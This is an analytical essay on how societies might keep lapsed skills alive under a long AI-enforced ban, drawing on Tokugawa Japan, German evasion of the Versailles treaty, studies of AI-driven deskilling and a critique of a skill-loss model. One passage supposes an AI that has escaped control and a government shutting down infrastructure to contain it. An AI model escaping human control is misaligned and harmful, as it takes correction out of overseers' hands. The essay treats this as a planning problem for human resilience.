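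In 1860 the *Kanrin Maru*, a steamer the shogunate had bought from the Dutch for $100,000, crossed the Pacific to the United States and returned. The National Diet Library credits the naval school for the voyage's success, and the Nippon Foundation's museum guide adds that an American survey captain named Brooke guided the ship. The school and Brooke probably both deserve credit, but the need for Brooke suggests that five years of instruction had not yet produced a crew that could cross an ocean alone. The shogunate sent students to the Netherlands in 1862 to learn more. Saga completed Japan's first practical home-built steamship in 1865, twelve years after the ban ended.

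The recovery also brought down the government that ordered it. The shogunate could not afford to rearm the whole coast itself, so it had to let the lords buy ships and guns, which the restrictions were meant to prevent. Among the keenest buyers were Satsuma and Choshu, two domains whose lords were old enemies of the shogunate, and they led the coalition that overthrew it in 1868. An enforcer that suspended a ban on war to meet an outside danger would run a similar risk, since people could keep the weapons after the danger passed.

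### Teachers from outside

Japan relied on foreign help for almost all of this. It received one steamer as a gift and bought another, hired instructors, copied foreign manuals, salvaged foreign iron and sent students abroad. Even Saga's furnace, the most self-reliant part of the recovery, depended on a description of a working foundry in Europe. The seven years from the end of the ship ban to the Pacific crossing are therefore how long rebuilding took with help from countries that had never stopped practising these skills.

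Under a worldwide AI-enforced prohibition, no neighbouring country would still practise the banned skill. People trying to revive it after eighty years would have old records, related trades such as swordsmithing, and whatever knowledge the enforcer had stored and would teach them. They could not hire a crew that had made the voyage the year before or inspect a factory where the method was still in use, and nobody could tell them from experience which parts of the manual were wrong.

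The same ban would also remove the kind of danger Japan faced. Perry was a threat because Americans had kept building warships, and the Dutch could help Japan because they had too. If only some countries accepted a ban, as could happen under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, its members would be in roughly Japan's position, since outsiders might coerce or teach them. If every country accepted it, no foreign fleet would arrive, but there would also be no foreign instructors to turn to if a threat came from somewhere else, such as the runaway mining machines.

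## The German army under the Treaty of Versailles

The German army found a foreign airfield while its ban was still in force, whereas Japan looked for foreign teachers after its ban on large ships had ended. The Treaty of Versailles took effect in January 1920 and denied Germany most of the means of fighting a modern war. German officers kept many of those abilities alive for thirteen years, and from 1933 Adolf Hitler's government used them to break the treaty. Anyone who wants to preserve skills under an AI-enforced ban has to explain how they would keep those skills from being used to break it.

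The treaty limited the army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, and restricted it to keeping order and guarding the frontiers. *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*, reproduced by the U.S. State Department, also dissolved the Great General Staff, the officers who had planned Germany's wars. Other articles abolished conscription and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Soldiers had to enlist for twelve years and new officers for twenty-five, which made it hard to build up a trained reserve by passing large numbers of men through the army.

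### How inspection worked

Three Allied commissions checked compliance on land, at sea and in the air. Under the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, inspectors could go anywhere in German territory as often as they liked and demand any document they thought necessary. The military commission had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks. Burns and Urquidi (1968) consider this too few in *Disarmament in Perspective*, but by 1924 the inspectors had visited nearly 7,000 factories.

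Many of the things Allied inspectors found also had peaceful uses. One British general on the commission asked whether a field kitchen was war material. Another ruled on which rifles were for sport and which for war, but admitted that the machinery for making both kinds was practically the same. Inspectors could only report a violation, and then the Allied governments had to agree on what to do about it. Britain usually favoured talks, while France favoured occupying more German territory.

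When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in January 1923 over unpaid reparations, Germany stopped cooperating and inspection lapsed for nearly two years. A general inspection in late 1924 found that the army had revived the General Staff under another name and was training short-term recruits. The Allies still withdrew the last commission on 31 January 1927. Marshal Foch, the senior Allied soldier, announced that Germany had fully complied, but Time magazine wrote that this was untrue and that Foch knew it. The League of Nations could still order an investigation of Germany but never did, according to the U.S. State Department's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)*.

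### A small army trained to lead a large one

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, made it into what historians call a leaders' army, a small force whose members train for posts above their own so that they can later command a much larger force. Some writers claim that 40,000 of the 100,000 men were non-commissioned officers. In the army of 1914 the proportion was about one in seventeen. The Allies ruled in 1926 that non-commissioned officers must not exceed a quarter of the enlisted men. The treaty's long terms of service probably helped Seeckt, because they gave the army years to prepare each man for promotion.

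The treaty banned the General Staff and "all similar organisations", but staff work continued in the Truppenamt, or Troop Office, which had sections for operations, organisation, intelligence and training. The Allies complained in 1925 that it was the old General Staff in disguise, and by 1929 British intelligence had found a section called "Generalstab" in the defence ministry's telephone directory. The historian Harold Gordon later argued that the Truppenamt was legal and necessary. Even a small army does need someone to plan for it, but the ban on similar organisations counts against his claim that the office was legal.

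Soon after the world war ended, Seeckt had also set several hundred officers to studying its lessons, and a new field manual drew on their reports. An inspector could not easily have tested whether this broke the treaty, because the army could legally have officers, officers had to learn their profession, and the most recent war was the obvious one to study.

Practice with forbidden weapons was only slightly harder to hide. On manoeuvres, soldiers used dummy armoured vehicles, and tractors served as light tanks. The British military attaché, Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, inspected an anti-tank gun with a wooden barrel but a steel carriage, shield and sights. He thought that if the army had real barrels in storage, it could arm every unit within hours.

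The army also did much that was plainly illegal. The British attaché in Berlin estimated that about 7,000 men received training in 1929 beyond what the treaty allowed. The army drew on private paramilitary groups and kept secret stores of weapons. In February 1927, a month after the inspectors left, the army's commander told the cabinet that his forces held about 350,000 illegal rifles and 12,000 machine guns, and that the ammunition would last for a single day of battle.

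### Designers and pilots abroad

Skills that depended on new machines were harder to preserve at home. In 1922 the arms firm Krupp set up a Dutch company and staffed it with its submarine designers from Kiel. A submarine built in Spain to German designs became the model for two later German submarines, and boats built in Finland became the model for another twenty-four. Aircraft makers worked through branches in Switzerland, Sweden, Denmark and Russia, and Krupp tested artillery at the Swedish Bofors works, which it controlled.

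German officials said that private firms working abroad did not violate the treaty. Burns and Urquidi mostly agree that this work kept to the letter of the treaty, but not to its spirit, since the armed forces paid for some of it. The navy also gained a good deal from designing ships within the rules. Its "pocket battleships" had welded hulls, which saved weight for armour and guns, and carried heavier guns than the cruisers other navies could build under their own treaties.

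The Soviet Union offered space to practise, which was more useful than design offices. It wanted German help in building an arms industry, and the German army, then called the Reichswehr, wanted artillery shells that it could neither make at home nor buy from the Allies. *Reichswehr und Rote Armee* (Speidel, 1953) describes a front company with offices in Berlin and Moscow that served both purposes. According to Korrell (2007), the Reichswehr also agreed with the Soviet air force in April 1925 to run a flying school at Lipetsk, south of Moscow.

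By 1933 about 120 fighter pilots had trained at Lipetsk. Nearly 100 observers, who flew with pilots to scout and direct artillery, trained there up to 1930, and about 80 more then trained at Brunswick in Germany. These numbers were small even for the time, but the army needed instructors and future commanders more than a fighting air force. The Kama tank school at Kazan closed in September 1933, according to WW2DB's *15 Sep 1933*. The Germans left Lipetsk the following month.

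The German army's chemical weapons venture in the Soviet Union went badly. A gas factory near Samara closed in 1925 after the Russians complained that the Germans were withholding information, and the big German chemical firms refused to help the army at home because they feared losing business abroad. By 1931 staff officers doubted whether the work should continue. Even if a government pays for a reserve, it can fail to preserve a skill held mainly by private industry.

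Burns and Urquidi conclude that the inspectors discovered every important violation. This is hard to reconcile with their own account of Germany's programme in the Soviet Union, which began in the early 1920s and became public only in 1926. The inspectors could go anywhere in Germany but had no access to Soviet sites such as Lipetsk.

### What the reserve was worth after 1933

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and decided late that year to triple the army to 300,000 men in twenty-one divisions. The army had been planning for a force of that size since 1925. Burns and Urquidi collect figures that show what Germany had at the start and how quickly it expanded:

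| Capacity | Before 1933 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | About 100,000 in 1932 | 240,000 or 290,000 in autumn 1934, depending on the historian |
| Tanks | Ten in 1931 | Krupp delivered 5 in August 1933 and 100 in 1934 |
| Aircraft | 70 military aircraft in 1931 | Factories built 30 aircraft a month in 1933 and 425 a month in 1936 |
| Submarines | None in Germany, but prototypes abroad | First German boats in 1935 |

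The submarines are the best evidence that a reserve can shorten rebuilding time. Hitler authorised the assembly of twelve at the start of 1935, and the first were finished that year. If the German navy had let its designers disperse in 1919, it would have had to begin with drawings and trials.

The army's progress was slower, taking about eighteen months to approach 300,000 men, mainly because it was short of weapons and equipment. It also ran short of trained leaders. In March 1935 Hitler announced a new target of 550,000 men, which would have required about 22,000 officers at the treaty army's ratio of one in twenty-five, compared with the 4,000 the treaty had allowed. Trained staff officers were extremely scarce, despite the effort that had gone into the Truppenamt.

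Historians disagree about how much the secret work mattered. John Wheeler-Bennett wrote that Seeckt had got round the treaty with "staggering success", and that once the inspectors left, industry began adapting its prototypes for mass production. Berenice Carroll, who studied the army's mobilisation plans, found no significant increase in rearmament after 1927. She thought that illegal production in the 1920s was modest and that most of the effort went into preparing to expand later. A secret German survey of 1928 supports her, since it found only three unauthorised firms making guns or ammunition.

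Burns and Urquidi side with Carroll. They attribute most of the increase in German strength before 1933 to things the treaty permitted, such as careful recruitment, good command and discipline. Stricter inspection would not have removed those advantages, which makes the case more troubling for anyone designing a ban. Carroll and Wheeler-Bennett agree that the army was preparing to expand quickly, but disagree about how many weapons it had.

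Money probably mattered more than secret preparation to the size of the forces Germany eventually built. In the 1920s the navy did not build all the ships it was allowed. It had the right to eight armoured ships and built three, partly for lack of funds. In April 1933 Hitler added 116 million marks to its budget of 186 million. Germany also had engineering and chemical industries that no disarmament treaty could have closed without wrecking the economy.

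The ban had also been short. A soldier who was twenty in 1918 was thirty-five in 1933, so even without Seeckt's work Germany would have had plenty of men who remembered how to fight. His reserve was most valuable in fields that had changed since the war, such as aircraft and tanks. After an eighty-year ban there would be no veterans, so a reserve would account for far more of any military skill that remained.

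### Time to respond

Germany's rearmament was slow for a breakout. Hitler decided to triple the army more than a year before he openly rejected the treaty in March 1935, and other governments knew a great deal about what was happening.

France sent Britain a dossier on German violations in August 1933. The British government put off answering for months because it feared an accusation would wreck the disarmament talks in Geneva. In January 1934 it warned that taking the matter to the League would bring Britain and France into direct conflict, and France apparently gave up. Many British officials also thought the treaty unfair, and Marshall-Cornwall had written that "petty restrictions engender petty evasions".

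Hitler was careful while he thought another country might try to stop him. One study that Burns and Urquidi cite argues that he kept rearmament quiet until March 1935, when Germany had safely regained the Saar, a coal region that France could easily have occupied. After that, he preferred to exaggerate it. The French helped him by counting Nazi paramilitaries as soldiers. In February 1934, Marshal Pétain told his government that Germany had 840,000 trained men. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, France did not realise how much stronger its own army was, and it was less willing to enforce the ban because it could not measure Germany's reserve.

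These failures make the German case weaker evidence against a reserve under a dependable enforcer, but they are also a reason for caution about an enforcer that might fail. The treaty disarmed only Germany, so its neighbours had large armies that could have stopped it. If an AI had disarmed every country and then stopped working, the first government to expand its reserve would face no standing army, and others might begin the kind of race to rebuild that worries critics of nuclear disarmament.

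### Studying war and preparing for it

An AI enforcer with worldwide reach would have found the school at Lipetsk and the money behind Krupp's Dutch company, and it could have acted without waiting for London and Paris to agree. But it would still have had to decide whether studying a forbidden activity counts as preparing for it.

The treaty was also meant to stop military study outside the army. In the U.S. State Department's *Chapter III.—Recruiting and military training (Art. 173 to 179)*, one article bars officers who had left the army from any military exercise, "whether theoretical or practical". Another forbids universities and clubs to "occupy themselves with any military matters", which, read literally, would have outlawed a history seminar on the campaigns of 1914. But the treaty still allowed 4,000 officers to study war as their profession, and an officer who learns to move a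 division to defend a frontier also learns much of what he would need to lead an attack across one.

Even an AI enforcer that could read intentions perfectly would learn only what people wanted at the time, and a reserve is supposed to last through several changes of government. Admiral Erich Raeder, who commanded the German navy from 1928, told the Nuremberg tribunal that all the navy's evasions of the treaty were meant to improve Germany's defences. Some naval officers may have believed that in 1925, but ten years later their work was available to Hitler.

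Another approach would be to measure how much an activity shortens rebuilding time. This would be fairer than banning whole subjects, and it would direct attention to staff training and design work instead of old rifles. But a reserve exists to shorten rebuilding time, so the test would restrict the most effective reserves the most.

The enforcer could instead let people study anything and step in when they began to build weapons or assemble troops. The night-watchman ASI could probably do this safely as long as the ASI kept working, since it could disarm an invader even at the last moment. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows much less of this, because it restricts teaching, as the Versailles treaty did. An openly licensed and capped reserve would fall between these two approaches.

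## Measured loss of skill: doctors, pilots, students and factories

Nobody tested Japan's gunners or Germany's pilots before and after they stopped practising, so we know roughly what they could still do when the bans ended, but not how fast they lost their other skills. Researchers have measured skill loss more carefully in people who hand part of their work to a machine. Most of these studies are recent, and their results conflict more than talk of deskilling suggests.

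### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large intestine and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Newer AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

Four Polish centres introduced one of these systems in late 2021. Their doctors then used it in some examinations but not others, so Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues could measure how well the doctors did without it. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the detection rate in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before the centres introduced the AI to 22.4 percent in the three months after. The comparison covered 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, who had each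 already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

The study was observational, so anything else that changed at the centres around the same time could explain the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI, so busier doctors may have missed more. Osmani also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect what they find.

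The result is more convincing because the change in patients should have pushed the detection rate up. Women made up 62 percent of patients before the AI arrived and 55 percent afterwards, and men are more likely to have adenomas. However, the doctors found cancer in eight patients after the AI arrived, compared with six before. They also found advanced adenomas about as often as before, so the ones they missed were probably less dangerous on average.

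The doctors may also have moved their attention elsewhere, which van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call skill reallocation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths might concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall, which does no harm until the AI is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses and that only proper trials could show whether the effect was real.

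*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) did not find a loss of skill. The trial followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent after giving it up, a difference that chance could easily produce. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate after giving up AI was about the same as their rate before using it.

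The Norwegian trial would probably have detected a drop among its experienced doctors as large as the Polish one, unless the loss was confined to polyps too small to be counted. It is weaker evidence about the other doctors, because they gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden some loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and the other Norwegian researchers suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were switching between assisted and unassisted examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether. The effect might therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI, as a habit of waiting for its prompt would. But a Japanese study makes this explanation less likely. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed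 a hospital that installed AI in half its examination rooms. Its doctors alternated between the two kinds of room for three years, and their unassisted detection did not decline. Those who had started with high detection rates kept improving.

Henry and East (2026) criticize the Japanese results in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They note that doctors found invasive cancer in 31 patients without AI but only 16 with it, in groups of equal size, and suspect that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged two centimetres across, large enough to see without AI. The dispute is mostly about how well doctors work with AI, but it also casts doubt on detection rate as a measure of skill, because a doctor could keep a high rate by finding many small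 growths while getting worse at finding the ones that matter.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Two larger studies did not find the same effect, so the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy is currently weak.

### Giving up sooner

Other experiments have found an effect within minutes. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online and gave them fraction problems or reading questions. Some participants, chosen at random, had a chatbot beside the problems, preloaded with the answers. It disappeared without warning before the last three problems, which everyone did alone.

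| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the first version, the researchers excluded people who could not solve a few of the early problems. Participants with the chatbot could pass this check by copying its answers, so more weak participants stayed in that group. The second version avoided this by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

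In the second version, participants who mainly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems on their own. Those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that explain some of this gap.

The result is better evidence of lost willingness than of lost ability, since people do not forget how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. The participants had less reason to try because their pay did not depend on their answers and they could skip questions without penalty. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasted until the next day. Willingness could still matter to people reviving a lapsed skill. Saga's founders failed at many castings before they produced a usable cannon, and a society used to immediate answers might give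 up earlier.

### Never learning in the first place

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who were still learning. They gave 52 software developers a learning task and let a randomly chosen group use AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the AI group scored 17 percent lower on a later test without AI and did not finish the task significantly faster. The developers who handed the work to the AI scored lowest. Because the study had only 52 participants, the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

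These developers had never acquired the skill, so they had not lost it. The same is true of the high-school students in an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, who practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse on an exam without it. A version of the chatbot that guided students instead of giving answers did less harm.

People who have lost a skill usually relearn it faster than they first learned it, and they can often tell that something is missing. Someone who never learned it has to start from the beginning and may not know what competent work looks like. The Polish doctors, if they lost any skill, could still draw on nearly three decades of experience, while the developers had no comparable experience.

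Under a long ban on war, soldiers who served before it would forget some of what they knew, and their children would never learn it. After about forty years, hardly anyone of working age would have served before the ban. Studies of learners are therefore better evidence about the later decades of a ban than studies of experts are.

### What pilots forget

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls, but they were much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of where the aircraft was and doing calculations in their heads. Because they had stopped flying altogether, their situation is closer to a ban than the situation of people who work alongside a machine.

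Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether automation had a similar effect on airline pilots. They put 16 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off one automatic system after another. Only two of the pilots ever practised with all the automatic guidance off, but most of the 16 still controlled the aircraft well. In the busiest part of the flight, when a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, they did worse with partial automation than with none. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets when they followed the computer's steering cues by hand, and 2 of 32 without them.

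The pilots had more trouble with tasks that required them to think ahead. None of them practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer, although all had once trained to do it. When they had to do it, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. When they flew by hand while the computer tracked the route, their altitude errors averaged less than 1,000 feet. Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they flew entirely by hand. The pilots whose attention wandered more did worse on the thinking tasks.

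In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach and concluded that automation erodes fine hand control. The main concern is long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month. This is compatible with the result from Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, because a pilot can become less precise without making such an error. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors, and in 2017 it again encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often.

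Arthur and colleagues found a similar pattern in many other kinds of work. Their 1998 meta-analysis combined 189 results from 53 articles on skills that people had stopped using. After more than a year, the average person's performance had fallen 1.4 standard deviations, which would put them below about 92 percent of people who had just finished training. People retained physical tasks better than mental ones, and tasks that called for speed better than those that called for accuracy. The 2025 meta-analysis of procedures with a physical component also found that speed held up better than accuracy.

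### Factories forget too

A firm can lose skill even if none of its workers forgets anything, because the workers may leave or move to other jobs. The economist C. Lanier Benkard measured this in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), a study of how Lockheed built its TriStar airliner. Lockheed's workers needed fewer hours for each aircraft as they gained experience, but needed more when orders fell in the 1970s and production slowed. Benkard estimated that the firm's accumulated experience shrank by about 4 percent a month. At that rate, about 61 percent of it would remain after a year and less than 1 percent after ten years.

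This describes a loss of efficiency, since Lockheed could still build the aircraft, but at greater cost. It never stopped production long enough to show whether it could lose the ability completely. The American nuclear weapons agency did stop making Fogbank, and it could not make good batches when it started again. A slow production line probably preserves a firm's essential knowledge, even as the firm loses much of its efficiency.

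Comparable figures for organisations that adopted AI and then gave it up are very hard to find. Amazon spent about three years on an experimental hiring tool and abandoned it because it marked down women. *AI Debris* points out that no independent account shows whether the tool had changed recruiters' judgement by then.

### The enrichment paradox

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) try to explain all of these losses with one mathematical model. The title comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise the animal populations that depend on it. In the model, better AI destabilises human ability in a similar way.

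The first equation describes how ability changes:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

Here *H* is human ability, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and *D* is the share of work that people delegate to AI. The first part of the equation is learning, at a rate set by α. People learn only from the work they still do themselves (1 − *D*). Learning is slow for people who know very little, because they build on what they already know, and it slows again near mastery, because little is left to learn. The small number ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, allows people to learn a little even from nothing, through schools and training. The second part is forgetting, which happens at a rate set by β and increases with *D*.

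The second equation describes how delegation changes:

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

The AI's ability is *K*. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond. They also copy each other, and δ sets how much the average level of delegation around them, *D̄*, influences them.

For any *K* below 1, a society following these equations can settle in one of two conditions, depending on where it starts. Either people keep full ability and delegate nothing, or they delegate everything and lose all ability. Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some random variation. Average human ability ended above 0.80 while AI ability stayed below 0.80, but it ended at 0.59 when AI ability was 0.85 and at 0.16 when AI ability was 0.90. Park and colleagues place a critical threshold at an AI ability of about 0.85,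 where human ability falls most steeply.

They estimate that AI crossed this line in March 2023, when GPT-4 averaged 86 percent of expert human performance on four professional tests. They also claim that requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI would preserve most human ability, and that a society that delegated tasks to AI for ten years might need centuries of practice to recover.

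### Testing the model

Park and colleagues estimate the forgetting rate β from four fields:

| Field | Estimated loss | Period | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Finding one's way with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Airline flying | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

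Each rate comes from a single measurement of loss over a single period. A curve with one adjustable number can always pass through one point, so these fits could not have failed. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that fitting one model to such different fields is still informative. The inputs are also unreliable. The colonoscopy figure is the Polish result, and the Norwegian trial would give a rate near zero. The flying figure comes from a test that 38 percent of pilots failed, which the model treats as a 38 percent loss of ability in every pilot.

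They also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, which is a better test because it uses 102 data points. But they substituted internet use for delegation and used only the first equation, so the test didn't cover the threshold, which depends on the second.

The threshold is doubtful for another reason. In the equations, full ability stops being stable only when *K* reaches 1. The figure of 0.85 comes from the simulation, where everyone began with an ability of about 0.8. People in the model delegate when AI is better than they are, so a threshold just above 0.8 may partly reflect that starting point. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis that long-term studies still need to test.

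In the model, when AI ability is 0.90, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks themselves raises their final ability from 0.159 to 0.305. That is a 92 percent improvement, but 0.305 is less than a third of full ability and well under half of the 0.8 that people started with. People would need to do about 40 percent of the work themselves to keep their ability above one half.

The claim about recovery matters most for a ban, and it conflicts with the first equation. Suppose that people have lost all their ability and then stop delegating completely, so that *D* = 0. The forgetting term disappears and leaves:

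d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)

To find how long recovery takes, collect the terms in *H* on one side and split the fraction in two:

α d*t* = [1/(1 + ε)] × [1/(*H* + ε) + 1/(1 − *H*)] d*H*

Adding this up from *H* = 0 to *H* = ½ gives the time *T* that people need to regain half their ability:

α*T* = ln[(1 + 2ε)/ε] / (1 + ε)

With ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is ln(102)/1.01, or about 4.6, so *T* is about 4.6/α. Park and colleagues instead give a recovery timescale of 1/(αε), which is 100/α. Their simulations use α = 0.05, so the equation gives about 92 steps, but they state about 2,000.

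Their figure reflects how slowly learning begins. It ignores that people in the model learn faster as they regain ability, so growth soon becomes exponential. Elsewhere, the paper reports a recovery time of 77.8 steps, which is almost exactly what the equation gives if people start with 1 percent of full ability instead of none.

Recovery in the model is therefore no slower than loss. Ability falls from 1 to 0.01 in about 154 steps under total delegation, using the forgetting rate from the simulations. If that decline took ten years, people could return to half their former ability in about five.

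The actual time depends on α, which the paper does not determine precisely. It estimates a value of 0.013 from school mathematics. If that is a yearly rate, regaining half of a lost ability would take about 350 years. But the matching forgetting rate is so low that people would lose only about 4 percent of their ability after ten years of total delegation.

None of this shows that people would recover quickly after a ban. The equation reduces schools, teachers and records to the single number ε, and making ε a hundred times smaller only doubles the recovery time. A society that had lost nearly all its teachers would very likely need more than twice as long to relearn a craft. In the equation, people with a little skill always improve by practising, but in reality they may lack a step of tacit knowledge that no amount of practice supplies.

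### When the work itself stops

Under a ban, people would not choose how much to delegate, so the model's second equation and its threshold would not apply. The studies also only partly apply, because most of the people in them kept working in their field. The Polish and Norwegian doctors still steered the camera and removed growths themselves while the AI marked spots on a screen. Casner's pilots flew more than 600 hours a year, and Lockheed kept building aircraft. The pilots of 1971 stopped for only four months, and they still had aircraft and instructors when they came back. Individual skill would therefore probably fade faster under a ban than in the studies of automation, but no study has followed a whole profession that stopped.

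Planning and judgement fade before physical control, and this is the finding that transfers best to a long prohibition. Ten years into a ban on war, former soldiers might still handle a rifle competently but struggle to organise a supply route. Tokugawa Japan ended up with good marksmen and no experienced commanders, but people there kept shooting, so it is not a clean example.

The forgetting rates may describe the first few years of a ban, but after that, retirement and death would remove more skill than forgetting would.

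Skill loss would also be harder to notice under a ban. Norway keeps a national register of colonoscopies, so a drop in a doctor's detection rate would show up in routine records. Under a ban there would be no routine work to record, and testing people properly would mean letting them do what the ban forbids. An enforcer might allow simulators like the one Casner and colleagues used. That simulator was trustworthy because engineers could compare it with real 747s, which were flying every day. Nobody could check a simulator of a banned activity against current practice. Weapon designers have had a milder version of this problem with their codes since testing stopped.

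## Proposals to keep human capacity in reserve

People living under a ban would probably not notice their skills fading, so somebody would have to decide in advance which skills to keep. Governments would then have to pay to maintain those skills through decades when nobody used them. A 2026 ICML position paper proposes a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve to plan for this.

### The Strategic Human Capacity Reserve

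The reserve is a response to deskilling and to what *Position* calls supersession, in which AI comes to exceed human expertise. Its aim is what the paper calls strategic resilience, a society's ability to "maintain power over critical systems relative to advanced AI".

Practice can slow deskilling, but it helps much less with supersession. Suppose an enforcer spends eighty years inventing ways to find hidden weapons. Officers who had kept up the original methods could not take over its work without also learning what the enforcer had discovered, which it might not be willing to teach.

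The paper calls for research on threat modelling, skill measurement and policy. The reserve is closer to a research programme than a finished design, because the choice of skills depends mainly on the threats planners expect, and who should pay is a policy question. Threat modelling is also poorly suited to preparing for unforeseen threats, since planners can only model dangers they have thought of. They could partly address this by favouring skills useful in many emergencies, such as moving supplies or running a large organisation without software.

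*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes one emergency in which such skills would matter. To contain an AI that had escaped control, a government might have to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure, which would do serious harm. The paper notes that the public cannot tell whether existing plans are adequate for losing that infrastructure nationwide. If people could keep hospitals and food distribution going by hand, fewer people would die in a shutdown, and a government might be more willing to order one.

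*The generative paradox* (2026) suggests measuring this reserve by counting the people who can do a task without AI, and tracking how many complete training, how many take on apprentices and how well they recover when automation fails. Nobody has yet validated these as measures of a society's stock of skill. Still, it is sensible to count apprentices as well as experts, because a reserve made up entirely of sixty-year-olds can look healthy for years before its members retire.

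The name has a small precedent in the US Department of State's *Strategic Management of Human Capital*, which describes a "strategic human capital reserve workforce". The department created it because it expected many specialised employees to retire. A scheme that relies on people who already have the knowledge can cover a gap of ten or twenty years, but a reserve for an eighty-year ban would need to train at least two further generations.

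### How large a reserve has to be

The most exact work on the size of a reserve is *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), by the economist Li Gan and Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The paper considers an organisation that relies on an automated checker to find errors. If the checker fails, staff must find the errors themselves, and any new training will take time to help.

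Suppose the staff need a capability of 1 to do the job acceptably, they lose 10 percent of their capability each period, and training that starts when the checker fails first counts four periods later. They have to make four decisions before it helps:

| Decision | Capability, starting from 1 | Capability, starting from 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| Second | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Third | 0.810 | 1.111 |
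| Fourth | 0.729 | 1.000 |

An organisation that starts with exactly what it needs falls short at the second decision. To have enough at the fourth, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, if a share *q* of capability survives each period, training takes *L* periods to count and the task requires *R*, the starting stock must be at least

*R* / *q*^(*L* − 1)

The exponent is *L* − 1 because the organisation makes its first decision before any loss has occurred.

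The 10 percent figure is only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. If a reserve lost 4 percent a month, as Benkard estimated for Lockheed's production experience, and training took a year to add to capability, the reserve would need to start with about 1.6 times the required capability. If training took five years, as it did for new weapon designers to become useful, the reserve would need to start with about eleven times the required capability. A well-run reserve should lose skill more slowly than a factory that is laying off workers, but hardly any government would pay for a reserve several times larger than it needed.

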